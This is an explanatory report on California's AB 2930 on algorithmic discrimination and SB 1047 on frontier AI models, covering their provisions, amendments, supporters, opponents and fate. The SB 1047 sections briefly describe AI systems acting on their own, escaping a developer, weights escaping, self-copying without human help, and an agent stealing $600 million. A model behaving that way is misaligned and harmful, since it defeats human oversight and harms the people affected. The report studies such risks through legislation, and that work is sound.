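**Notice and explanation.** If Maria, the rejected applicant in the Colorado example, had applied to a California employer under AB 2930, she would have received a description of what the software measured and a summary of its latest impact assessment, which a Colorado employer could withhold. She would have received this notice before the decision, and it had to be available in any language spoken by at least 1% of Californians. After the decision, she would have received an explanation of its main factors and a chance to correct her data. AB 2930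 required an explanation for successful applicants too, whereas Colorado required one only for adverse decisions.

AB 2930 would have let a person ask the deployer to use another process if the decision rested solely on the tool's output and an alternative was technically feasible. In Maria's case, the employer could have argued that a recruiter made the decision, and Maria could have replied that the recruiter never opened her file because the software had ranked it too low. The Assembly privacy committee's staff read "solely" to mean that no human had any discretion. Mahoney recommended extending the right to decisions in which a tool was a substantial factor, but Bauer-Kahan did not make that change. Unlike Colorado's law, AB 2930 also included no right of appeal.

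Each company also had to put at least one employee in charge of compliance and promptly investigate any problem that employee raised. Deployers with fewer than 55 employees were exempt from this duty and from the assessments, unless their tools had affected more than 999 people in the previous year. Only public officials could enforce the bill, and they had to give a company time to fix a violation before seeking a court order.

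### Supporters and opponents in July 2024

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024), prepared for the hearing on July 2, lists 13 organisations supporting the bill and 26 opposing it. The supporters included Consumer Reports; the Center for Democracy and Technology; the Greenlining Institute, which works on racial and economic equity; and TechEquity, which works on the technology industry's effects on workers and tenants.

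Most of these supporters had withheld full support in April, when they asked for five changes. They wanted to stop companies from escaping the bill by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendations, and they wanted better notices, stronger enforcement and independent auditors. They also wanted the bill to exclude the management of existing workers, because AI at work can cause many harms besides discrimination and other laws already apply there. Bauer-Kahan closed the rubber-stamp loophole and improved the notices. She did not require independent auditors or exclude worker management, but most of the coalition came to fully support the bill.

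Microsoft and Workday are missing from the July list, but this does not show that they changed their positions. The California Chamber of Commerce is missing too, and CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024), a page that collects the bill's texts, votes and analyses, lists the Chamber as opposed on the day of the hearing.

The opponents included Google, Verizon, Kaiser Permanente and associations of banks, insurers and hospitals. Banks, insurers and health care companies each asked for their own industry to be exempt, arguing that other laws already regulated it. Colorado had made special provisions for all three. The Consumer Technology Association objected that companies would have to assess every covered tool, however small the risk. CCIA's *Floor Alert* (2024), another coalition document, warned that overregulation could slow credit approvals and fraud detection and hold back tools that might reduce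 human bias.

### Why two civil-liberties groups opposed it

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, also opposed the bill for different reasons. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's April analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, quotes the EFF's letter at length.

EFF's first concern was that companies could "self-certify their way out of regulation". At the time, the bill covered only tools specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, to be a controlling factor in decisions, and nobody would check a company's claim that its tool fell outside that definition. EFF also thought a single set of standards could not suit areas as different as hiring and criminal justice, and it recommended smaller bills.

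The letter's most important argument was that the bill might weaken existing protections. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act guarantees everyone equal treatment by businesses, but AB 2930 prohibited only "unjustified" differences, a term it did not define. EFF feared that a company might escape the older, broader law because it had used an algorithm, and that courts would spend years working out how the two laws fit together. EFF also gave the example of warehouse work, where AB 2930 covered software that assigns tasks but lacked an existing labour law's limits on the use of data about workers' speed.

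Later amendments addressed much of this criticism. In April Bauer-Kahan added a clause saying that the bill did not replace rights under other laws. In June she replaced the word "unjustified" and removed the requirement that a tool be specifically developed for decisions. A company would still have decided for itself whether its tool could alter an outcome. EFF was still listed as an opponent on August 28, though such lists may include positions taken on earlier versions of a bill.

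It is less clear why ACLU California Action, which lobbies for the American Civil Liberties Union in the state, opposed the bill. The group was not on the lists of opponents in April but was on the Senate committee's list by the July hearing, and none of the legislature's analyses explains why. It may have shared EFF's concerns or disliked the June amendments, but both explanations are guesses. The amendments replaced the ban on discriminatory results with a ban on unmitigated risks and exempted impact assessments from public records requests.

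### Whether existing civil-rights law was enough

EFF worried that the bill would weaken civil-rights law. Google argued that much of the bill was unnecessary because of civil-rights law. In its letter to the Senate committee, Google objected that "unjustified" treatment or impacts had no clear meaning and no connection to what California law already prohibited. It proposed replacing "unjustified" with "unlawful" and "contributes to" with "results in".

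Google thought that even with those changes, the bill would hold people and software to different standards. In its view, discrimination that is illegal without AI is also illegal with it, and the legislature should amend the older statutes if they did not clearly cover software.

The June amendments adopted "unlawful" but kept "contributes to", so using a tool could still violate the bill even if the tool was only one of several causes of unlawful discrimination. In its letter, Google accepted that a law could require impact assessments, governance and transparency, and punish companies that failed to provide them. Its main dispute with Bauer-Kahan was over a separate prohibition on discrimination by software.

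The Chamber of Commerce argued more broadly that existing laws already dealt with algorithmic discrimination because they protect rights regardless of the technology. It was mostly right that the conduct was already illegal. When the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff examined the claim, they found that the state's two main civil-rights statutes might not cover some areas in the bill, such as education, utilities and some health care. But other statutes filled some of the gaps, and the staff thought that California law arguably prohibited discrimination in all the listed industries in some way.

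Supporters were more concerned with how anyone would detect discrimination. Consumer Reports, Equal Rights Advocates and the Greenlining Institute wrote that before selling or using a tool, companies should have to test it and fix discriminatory outcomes, and that people should know when a tool was judging them. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan went further in her office's *Assembly Passes Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan’s Groundbreaking Bill to Eliminate Bias in AI Decision-making* (2024), claiming that algorithmic bias, unlike human decisions, faced "no check or accountability". This was an overstatement, since discrimination law applies to both, but an applicant who does not know that software rejected her is unlikely to sue.

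The two sides could draw different conclusions from the evidence on mortgages. The Assembly privacy committee cited an investigation by The Markup, a news organisation, which found that in 2019 lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white applicants. The comparison did not isolate the effect of software, and lending discrimination was already illegal. If the gap was unlawful, existing law had failed to prevent it, which supports the case for testing in advance. But AB 2930 would not have prohibited a gap that lenders could justify, once its definition included the word "unlawful".

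The Senate Appropriations Committee's staff raised the opposite problem in August. Existing law prohibits unlawful discrimination outright, they wrote, while AB 2930 might permit some of it as long as a company had "mitigated" the risk by its own standards. The Judiciary Committee had already answered this objection in its analysis. The bill would add to existing law, so a company could not use compliance with the bill as a defence in a lawsuit under an older statute. The Appropriations staff's other objection, that the new standard was vague, was stronger.

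### The August cut to employment

The Appropriations analysis also estimated the bill's cost to the state. The courts' governing body expected to spend $14.7 million in the first year because courts used automated tools to make bail recommendations and reduce some fines. The Civil Rights Department expected annual costs between the low millions and the low tens of millions of dollars. The committee guessed that local agencies might each spend tens of millions per year, or billions in total. That seems implausible for a small town using one purchased tool, but California was facing large budget deficits.

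The privacy agency also objected, warning that businesses would face two overlapping sets of requirements. It was writing its own rules on automated decisions, which, like the bill, required risk assessments, notices and a right to opt out. Its staff recommended supporting the bill if it was amended, including to give the agency power to enforce all of it. The board postponed a decision in July, according to Consumer Watchdog's *The Tech Bills The California Privacy Agency Has Eyes On*.

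On August 15 the Appropriations Committee passed the bill 4–2 with major amendments. The amendments removed housing, education, health care, credit, utilities and criminal justice, leaving three kinds of employment decision: hiring and firing, pay and promotion, and the automated assignment of tasks. They also deleted government agencies from the definitions of developer and deployer and removed the privacy agency's role, leaving the Civil Rights Department as the only enforcer. A few words about government benefits and penalties remained, but with public agencies excluded, they could have applied only to private companies involved in those decisions.

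The committee did not explain the amendments. Cost is a good explanation for removing public agencies but a weaker one for removing private landlords, banks and hospitals, which would have paid for their own assessments. Covering fewer companies would, however, also have meant fewer complaints for the Civil Rights Department. The landlord, banking and hospital industries had lobbied for exemptions, and the amendments gave them most of what they wanted. It is reasonable to suspect a connection, but the committee's analysis does not mention one.

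The cut was awkward for the bill's supporters. It removed the protections for tenants, patients and borrowers, and much of what remained covered pay, task assignment and other decisions about existing workers, which the coalition had asked in April to exclude. The banks' and hospitals' associations were still listed as opponents, perhaps because their members are also employers.

### Why the bill stopped on August 31

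The Senate amended the bill again on August 28, after voting 31–9 to suspend a rule on legislative deadlines. The new text gave the Civil Rights Department the power to demand impact assessments, a power the bill had given no agency since the August 15 amendments. It also applied to "automated decision systems" instead of AI systems. The new term included some systems that use statistical modelling or data analysis, with listed exceptions such as spam filters and calculators.

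These changes left only August 31, the last day of the session, to pass the bill, because California's constitution requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a house passes it. The Senate would have had to vote that day, and the Assembly would have had to accept the Senate's changes before midnight. Instead, Senator Thomas Umberg, who had voted for the bill in July as chair of the Judiciary Committee, asked to move it to the inactive file.

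The official history records Umberg's request but gives no reason for it. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Landmark AI Discrimination Bill Stalls Out in California Legislature* (2024), published three days later, reported that the bill had been "poised for passage" but that lawmakers could not agree on a final version in time. This explanation fits the late amendments, but the firm named no source. The firm also wrote, incorrectly, that companies would have had to submit their assessments to the government every year. The final text required companies to submit them only on request.

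The bill may have lacked the votes to pass, but that is not obvious. The Assembly had passed a much broader version with 50 votes, nine more than it needed. In the Senate, where a bill needs 21 votes, 31 members had agreed to allow the late amendments, though some of them might have voted against the bill itself. Bauer-Kahan may also have preferred to try again in 2025 rather than accept a law limited to employment, and the fight over SB 1047, which passed that same week, may have played a part. The available evidence supports a failure to settle the text in time more than these other explanations, but it does not show who objected or to what.

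## What California's SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 passed both houses in the last week of August 2024, while AB 2930 was stalling. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), put most duties on developers of covered models. A developer would have had to plan for catastrophes before training a model, test the model before using or releasing it, and hire an outside auditor every year.

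### Which models the bill covered

Until 2027, the bill would have covered a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, excluding salaries and data.

The bill set lower thresholds for *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on additional data. A company that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model, at a computing cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

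For new models, the two tests meet at a price of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, since $100 million ÷ 10²⁶ comes to that. If computing costs more than $1, any model above 10²⁶ operations also passes the cost test. If it costs less, some models above 10²⁶ operations fall outside the bill. Three invented models show how this works:

| Model | Operations | Price per 10¹⁸ operations | Computing cost | Covered? |
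|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a new model | 2 × 10²⁶ | $0.80 | $160 million | Yes |
| Birch, a new model trained later | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $0.50 | $75 million | No |
| Cedar, made by another company by fine-tuning Alder | 4 × 10²⁵ | $0.50 | $20 million | Yes |

Birch falls outside the bill because computing has become cheaper, although it might be more capable than Alder if training methods have also improved. Cedar cost much less than Birch but is covered because it was built from a covered model.

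From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, would have set both thresholds for computing operations by regulation and updated them every year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation, so covering a cheap model like Birch would have required a new law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in June 2024 that the legislature might have to act if models costing less than $100 million proved dangerous.

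A developer's duties also extended to *covered model derivatives*, such as unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The definition included a copy with less fine-tuning than Cedar only if that fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded most modifications people make to models, because they cost far less. This was probably a drafting mistake; elsewhere, the bill required developers to plan for modifications of every size.

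### What counted as a critical harm

The bill was concerned only with critical harms, which a covered model or a derivative had to cause or "materially enable". There were four kinds:

1. The creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
2. Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries out the attacks or provides precise instructions for them.
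3. Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight. The conduct must result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. It must also be conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, and specifically a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
4. Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

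Under the third kind, courts would not have had to decide whether software can intend anything. If an AI agent acting with little supervision moved $600 million out of other people's bank accounts, a court would have asked whether a person who did the same would be guilty of theft. The bill did not define "mass casualties", and it left courts to decide which other harms were comparable under the fourth kind.

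The definition excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, harms from a larger software system if the model within it did not materially contribute to the danger, and harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

The words "ordinary person" were a late addition. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that a model that combined obscure virology papers into a method for making a bioweapon should not be exempt just because each paper was public.

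### Duties before training

Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded attackers. The developer would also have had to write a *safety and security protocol*, make a senior employee responsible for following it, and review the protocol every year.

The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for unreasonable risks of critical harm, what safeguards it would use, and when it would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it, but the bill did not say which tests to run or what results were good enough. The developer had to publish the protocol and send a copy to the attorney general. The developer could redact trade secrets, confidential information and anything whose release might endanger the public, but the attorney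 general could demand the full version.

Several companies already had policies similar to the protocols the bill would have required. In a letter of July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, compared the protocols to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish such frameworks. The bill would have made this voluntary practice a legal duty and held companies accountable to the state for breaking their own published rules.

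The hardest part of the protocol was probably its treatment of later modifications. A developer had to explain how its tests accounted for what other people might do to the model, including removing its safeguards. The first developer would have remained responsible after others fine-tuned the model using up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, almost a third of the operations in a model at the 10²⁶ threshold. In June the Assembly privacy committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much fine-tuning. OpenAI told customers that a model's behaviour started to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The final bill kept the 3 × 10²⁵ figure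 but required only reasonable care, not a guarantee.

### Shutdown and the "kill switch"

The developer would also have had to be able to carry out a *full shutdown* promptly, which meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative it controlled. The developer would have had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company relied on the model.

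Under the final text of SB 1047, a developer that published the files of a model covered by the bill would have had to be able to shut down copies on its own servers, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Many people believed that the bill required a kill switch inside every copy, which would have made it nearly impossible to release an open-source model.

The misreading had some basis in earlier drafts. The Senate Judiciary Committee used the words "kill switch" in its analysis for an April hearing. The April 8 version of the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies and derivatives on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without saying that this person had to be the developer. By early June the bill exempted some licensed copies, an exception the California Chamber of Commerce called hard to interpret. The privacy committee then limited the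 duty for derivatives to those "controlled by a developer", and the final bill applied the same limit to the original model.

Even so, a business that used Alder through its developer's servers could have lost access in a shutdown. Kohler reports that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li expected the shutdown requirement to discourage people from building on such models. Her concern made more sense for hosted models than for downloaded ones.

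### Duties before use or release

After training, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and try to ensure that people could trace the model's actions to that model.

A developer would have had to meet these duties before releasing a model publicly or using it internally for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. For example, Alder's developer would have had to complete the assessment before its own engineers could use Alder to write software. This matters because a dangerous model could cause harm inside the company, or escape from it, before any customer had access.

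The bill would have prohibited using or releasing a model in these ways if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A small or well-controlled risk would not have triggered the ban. The bill set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable", so the developer would have judged the risk first, and a court might later have disagreed.

A developer would not have needed a permit to train or release a model, although some opponents described the bill as a licensing system. The developer would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days after first using or releasing the model, but no state official would have had to approve it. The attorney general could have gone to court to stop a violation, as under many other laws.

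The June version came closer to licensing. From 2028, it would have required developers to get a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The privacy committee proposed this in the same analysis where it denied that the bill created "a state-sponsored licensing regime". The requirement was dropped that summer.

### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

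From January 1, 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it was complying with the bill, and to publish the auditor's report, again with permitted redactions. The Government Operations Agency would have written binding rules for audits, but these were not due until January 1, 2027, so auditors in the first year would have had to rely on their profession's best practices. They would also have had to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, which is harder than checking that it had published a document.

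Every year, the chief technology officer or a more senior executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance. The statement would have had to include an assessment of what critical harms the model might cause and whether the protocol might fail to prevent them.

Developers had 72 hours to report a *safety incident* to the attorney general. An incident was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

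- the model acted on its own, other than at a user's request
- someone stole, leaked, misused or gained unauthorised access to its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or the weights escaped
- important technical or administrative controls failed
- someone used the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm

In most cases, a developer would have had to report an incident whether or not it had caused harm. If thieves copied Alder's weights on Monday and the company found out on Tuesday, it would have had until Friday to report the theft, even if the thieves had not yet run the model.

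The whistleblower section prohibited developers and their contractors from stopping employees from reporting violations of the bill to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for doing so. It also protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, even if the model was below the bill's thresholds and the company had broken no law. The protection also covered corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give the person who complained monthly updates.

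### Customer checks and CalCompute

The bill would also have regulated companies that operate very large computing clusters, because developers do not always own the computers they train on. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment method and purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would have had to keep its records for seven years.

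The operator would have had to be able to shut down the resources that such a customer was using to train or run models. This was the only shutdown duty that could have applied to a model after its developer had given it away, and it applied only when an enormous customer was using the model on a rented cluster.

The last part of the bill proposed *CalCompute*, a public computing cluster. Few universities or start-ups can afford the computers that large AI models need, and Wiener, quoted in the privacy committee's analysis, said CalCompute would let start-ups, researchers and community groups help develop such models. Earlier versions required the state's Department of Technology to hire consultants to create the cluster, but in June Wiener agreed to place it in California's university system.

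The final bill required only a plan for CalCompute, a computing cluster. If the legislature provided money, a 14-member group, including academics, labour representatives and technical experts, would have had to deliver the plan by January 1, 2026. It would have covered the cluster's cost, who could use it and how to house it within the University of California if possible. Senator Scott Wiener included CalCompute again in SB 53 in 2025, according to his office.

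### How the bill changed between February and June 2024

The bill that Wiener introduced in February had no cost threshold. It covered a model if training took more than 10²⁶ operations or if the model performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The second test could have applied to a small company that found a cheaper way to train a good model. By early June, Wiener had dropped the performance test and added the $100 million threshold. The legislature's analyses do not record who asked for these changes.

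The early bill also required developers to determine, before training a model, whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it would have a hazardous capability, meaning the ability to help cause one of the listed catastrophes. A developer that could exclude this certified so under penalty of perjury and avoided most other duties. Otherwise, the developer needed safeguards and could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained. The final bill did not include this ban on training.

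Wiener later renamed this procedure the "limited duty exemption" and required "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe. The Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer could not test a model before it existed, but could not train it before determining that it was safe. The privacy committee agreed that the procedure was confusing and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to comply in full.

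The committee's other June amendments mostly made the bill stricter too. One closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model onto different computers and call the copy an exempt derivative. The bill had also told developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, which the staff feared might only mean trying not to. Another amendment replaced that wording with a clear prohibition.

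The June amendments also changed who was responsible for a modified model. In April, the bill held the original developer responsible for derivatives, however much other people changed them. By early June, it made whoever fine-tuned a model responsible if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original training compute. The committee replaced that percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

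### The August amendments

Most of the August changes made the bill easier on developers. Wiener announced them on August 15, when the bill left the suspense file. The clearest record of who wanted what is Anthropic's July letter, addressed to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic offered its support only if the legislature made all of its changes, and it got many of them:

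| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Remove a rule that developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices | Removed |
| Count fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million minimum, with no 10% rule |
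| Stop requiring full details of tests before training | Details due before use or release |
| Remove customer checks for computing clusters | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Kept at 72 hours |
| Remove the open-ended fourth kind of critical harm | Kept |
| Remove whistleblower duties involving contractors | Narrowed |

In a second letter, sent to Governor Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the result as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Others also influenced the changes. Calvin attributes the end of uniform pricing to start-ups and larger companies, and Kohler links the $10 million minimum to concerns among open-source developers.

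Before the August amendments, SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office funded by fees on companies. The division would have reviewed developers' certifications, advised the attorney general on possible violations, accredited auditors and published anonymised incident reports. Anthropic objected that it would have broad, vague powers and no experience of building frontier models. Under the amended bill, the Government Operations Agency would instead have set thresholds, written audit rules and issued non-binding safety guidance, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board first appeared in the June version with five members, and the August amendments added specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

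Under the final bill, developers would have sent their reports to the attorney general instead. That office has lawyers who can bring a case, but the bill did not give it dedicated technical staff to read the reports. Ari Kagan, co-founder of the AI company Momentum, told CalMatters that losing the division weakened the bill, though he still wanted it to pass.

Earlier versions of the bill required executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a person to state something they know is false, so an executive who honestly misjudged a model would not have committed it. The April version also protected developers who made a good-faith error in the pre-training determination, if they reported it promptly and stopped using the model until they complied with the other duties. The final bill required a signed statement without the penalty of perjury, though Calvin noted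 that existing law on false documents would still apply.

**Reasonable care.** Before the August version, the bill required a protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The August version instead required the developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing one. Suppose a developer runs every test that experts recommend, but a user later finds a way to obtain instructions for a weapon. Compliance would originally have depended on whether the protocol gave good grounds for confidence that the model was safe, but the new wording changed the test to whether a prudent developer would have done more.

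Calvin explained the change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. He also pointed out that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing injury law. Anthropic had already used the phrase in its July letter, which proposed that courts consider the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. The final bill adopted that idea and listed several other factors, including how the protocol compared with those of similar developers.

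Two of the August changes made the bill stricter. According to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which collects the summaries of successive versions, audits would have started in 2026 instead of 2028. Developers would also have had to publish their protocols and audit reports, which earlier versions required them only to send to the state. Anthropic had asked for public protocols but not for earlier audits.

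Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024) that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities or open-source developers. This was too harsh on the fine-tuning rule, which permanently exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying a covered model. But a university or non-profit releasing its own covered model would have had the same duties as Google, and the bill's only help with the cost of computing was a plan for CalCompute.

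## The campaign over SB 1047 and the governor's veto

By the time SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom, it had divided both the AI industry and the Democratic Party. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had publicly criticised it, although a fellow San Francisco Democrat had introduced it.

### The three sponsors

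In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its *author*, and the outside groups that help write it and campaign for it are its *sponsors*. SB 1047 had three sponsors.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying partner of the Center for AI Safety, brought technical knowledge and contacts among researchers. The Center is a San Francisco non-profit led by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. In 2023 it organised a one-sentence statement in which hundreds of experts and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In a submission to a Senate committee, which CalMatters reproduces, the Center quoted METR, a Berkeley non-profit that had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR thought it was no longer obvious that more capable models would be unable to cause catastrophic harm or copy themselves without human help. This was an argument for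 testing new models, and METR was not reporting that any existing model was dangerous.

Hendrycks also advised Musk's company xAI. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he gave up equity worth about $20 million when critics called his stake in an AI company a conflict of interest. The blog's author supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources among its campaigners.

Encode Justice brought young volunteers and publicity to the campaign. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 as a teenager in San Jose, and at 19 she was one of the bill's two main witnesses at the Assembly privacy committee's hearing in June 2024. She said a handful of companies were shaping her generation's future without its consent, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Late in the campaign, Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of the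 actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, was more interested in who would profit from AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, it came up with CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. It also defended the rule requiring cloud companies and developers to publish uniform prices, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both computing power and large models and could favour their own partners. The August amendments removed the pricing rule and reduced CalCompute to a plan, so this sponsor lost most of what it wanted from the bill.

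### Other supporters

The best-known scientists in favour of the bill were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. In an August letter, they joined the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in calling the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, opposed the bill.

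A Senate committee's list from spring 2024 has 41 supporters, including the sponsors, and nine opponents, all business associations. Most of the supporters were AI safety groups and small technology companies, such as Elicit and Imbue. The supporters also included a district council of the iron workers' union, and the Service Employees International Union added its support in June. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposed AB 2930, said at the June hearing that it would support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it.

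Musk's endorsement in August was useful to the campaign because it was hard to describe him as opposed to technology or allied with California's Democrats. SAG-AFTRA's letter to the governor was mostly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, which the bill did not address. A later open letter from people in show business dealt more directly with catastrophic risk.

Opponents also published a poll that described the bill in hostile terms. Supporters responded with a poll whose wording they had negotiated with critics. It found that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. The second poll was fairer, but many respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 before the pollster described it to them.

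### Anthropic's qualified verdict

After the August amendments made many of the changes Anthropic had requested, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. Astral Codex Ten counts this as support, but Amodei did not ask the governor to sign.

The letter is still one of the most useful documents of the campaign because it set out both sides and came from a company that would have had to comply with the bill. Amodei thought companies like his could manage the compliance burden. He valued the requirement that developers be honest about their safety policies and test results, since nothing yet stopped them from misleading the public about either. He also thought that linking liability to the quality of a company's safety policy would give the company a reason to write a good one. He expected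 serious misuse of AI in biology or cyberattacks to become possible in as little as one to three years.

Amodei's main worry was that the state could enforce the bill before any harm had occurred, through the attorney general's power to seek court orders and the mandatory audits. He thought these powers were manageable if officials used them with restraint. He also blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, writing that until very late they had underrated the need to avoid unnecessary burdens.

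### The opposition

Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI. OpenAI thought that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created legal uncertainty, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

Some critics portrayed the bill as a scheme by the largest companies to burden their smaller rivals. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill would entrench the biggest developers. Three of those companies opposed the bill, which is good evidence that they did not want it, though a law can protect large companies even if they dislike it.

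**Investors and start-ups.** The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the loudest public campaign against the bill. Astral Codex Ten calls that campaign dishonest. The investors Ron Conway and Reid Hoffman also opposed the bill, as did Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator. Conway was a major donor to Newsom and had given $200,000 to fight the 2021 attempt to recall the governor.

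At the June hearing, a representative of a small San Diego company that forecasts local weather for farmers acknowledged that the bill would not cover its model. But the company worried that small firms, which adapt large models built by others, could lose access to those models if a large developer had to shut one down, and that the added risk might discourage investment.

The California Chamber of Commerce led the trade associations that opposed the bill, which included TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. Ronak Daylami, who represented the Chamber at the hearing, called the June amendments the most substantial improvement so far but said they did little to address the Chamber's main objections. Some associations wanted to change the bill more than defeat it. California Life Sciences, for example, asked for an exemption for its industry.

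Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was the most influential critic among the academics and open-source advocates. Her August article in *Fortune* argued that the bill would badly damage open-source AI. Members of Congress cited it without mentioning that she had founded a start-up worth over a billion dollars with money from Andreessen Horowitz. This was worth disclosing, but it does not show that her argument was wrong or that she made it for money.

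**Members of Congress.** On August 15, eight Democratic representatives from California, including Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom with serious concerns about the bill. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly, acknowledging that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity but still seeing "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Pelosi had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Astral Codex Ten mentions that Wiener and Pelosi's daughter were potential rivals to succeed Pelosi in Congress, but offers no evidence that this affected Pelosi's position.

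### Open models

The final text narrowed the shutdown duty, which addressed the fear that the bill would require a kill switch in every downloaded copy. Open models still posed a harder problem, because a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot see how people use them or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. If tests showed that a modified copy could help someone make a biological weapon, reasonable care might well have required keeping the weights private. Daylami argued that the liability would make it risky to develop either open or closed models in California.

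Wiener replied that he wanted to encourage open-source work and that the $100 million threshold exempted almost everyone doing it. This addressed the concerns of universities and small companies, but not those of Meta, which published the weights of its best models, or of the many people who built on them. The bill could have made it harder to release the largest models openly. Its supporters could reasonably defend that, since no one can recall a published model after discovering that it is dangerous.

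### Misuse by other people

The San Diego company's representative compared AI to mathematics and argued that the government should punish people who use either one to cause harm, not expect the maker of a general tool to predict every misuse. Daylami similarly objected that developers faced severe penalties although they were only one link in a chain of companies.

Wiener answered that the bill asked developers to reduce serious risks, not eliminate them. Revanur added that the bill built on existing injury law. Anthropic's letter supported them on whether developers could reduce such risks in practice, since Amodei thought precautions by a model's original developer could greatly reduce misuse by others.

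Astral Codex Ten gives the clearest reason for regulating developers. If Meta releases a model and al-Qaeda retrains it for terrorism, a law that applies only to whoever adapted the model will do nothing, because terrorists will not comply with California's regulations. The argument is strong for deliberate attacks but much weaker for accidents at an ordinary business, which has assets and a reputation to lose and can be expected to obey the law.

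### Whether California should act, and when

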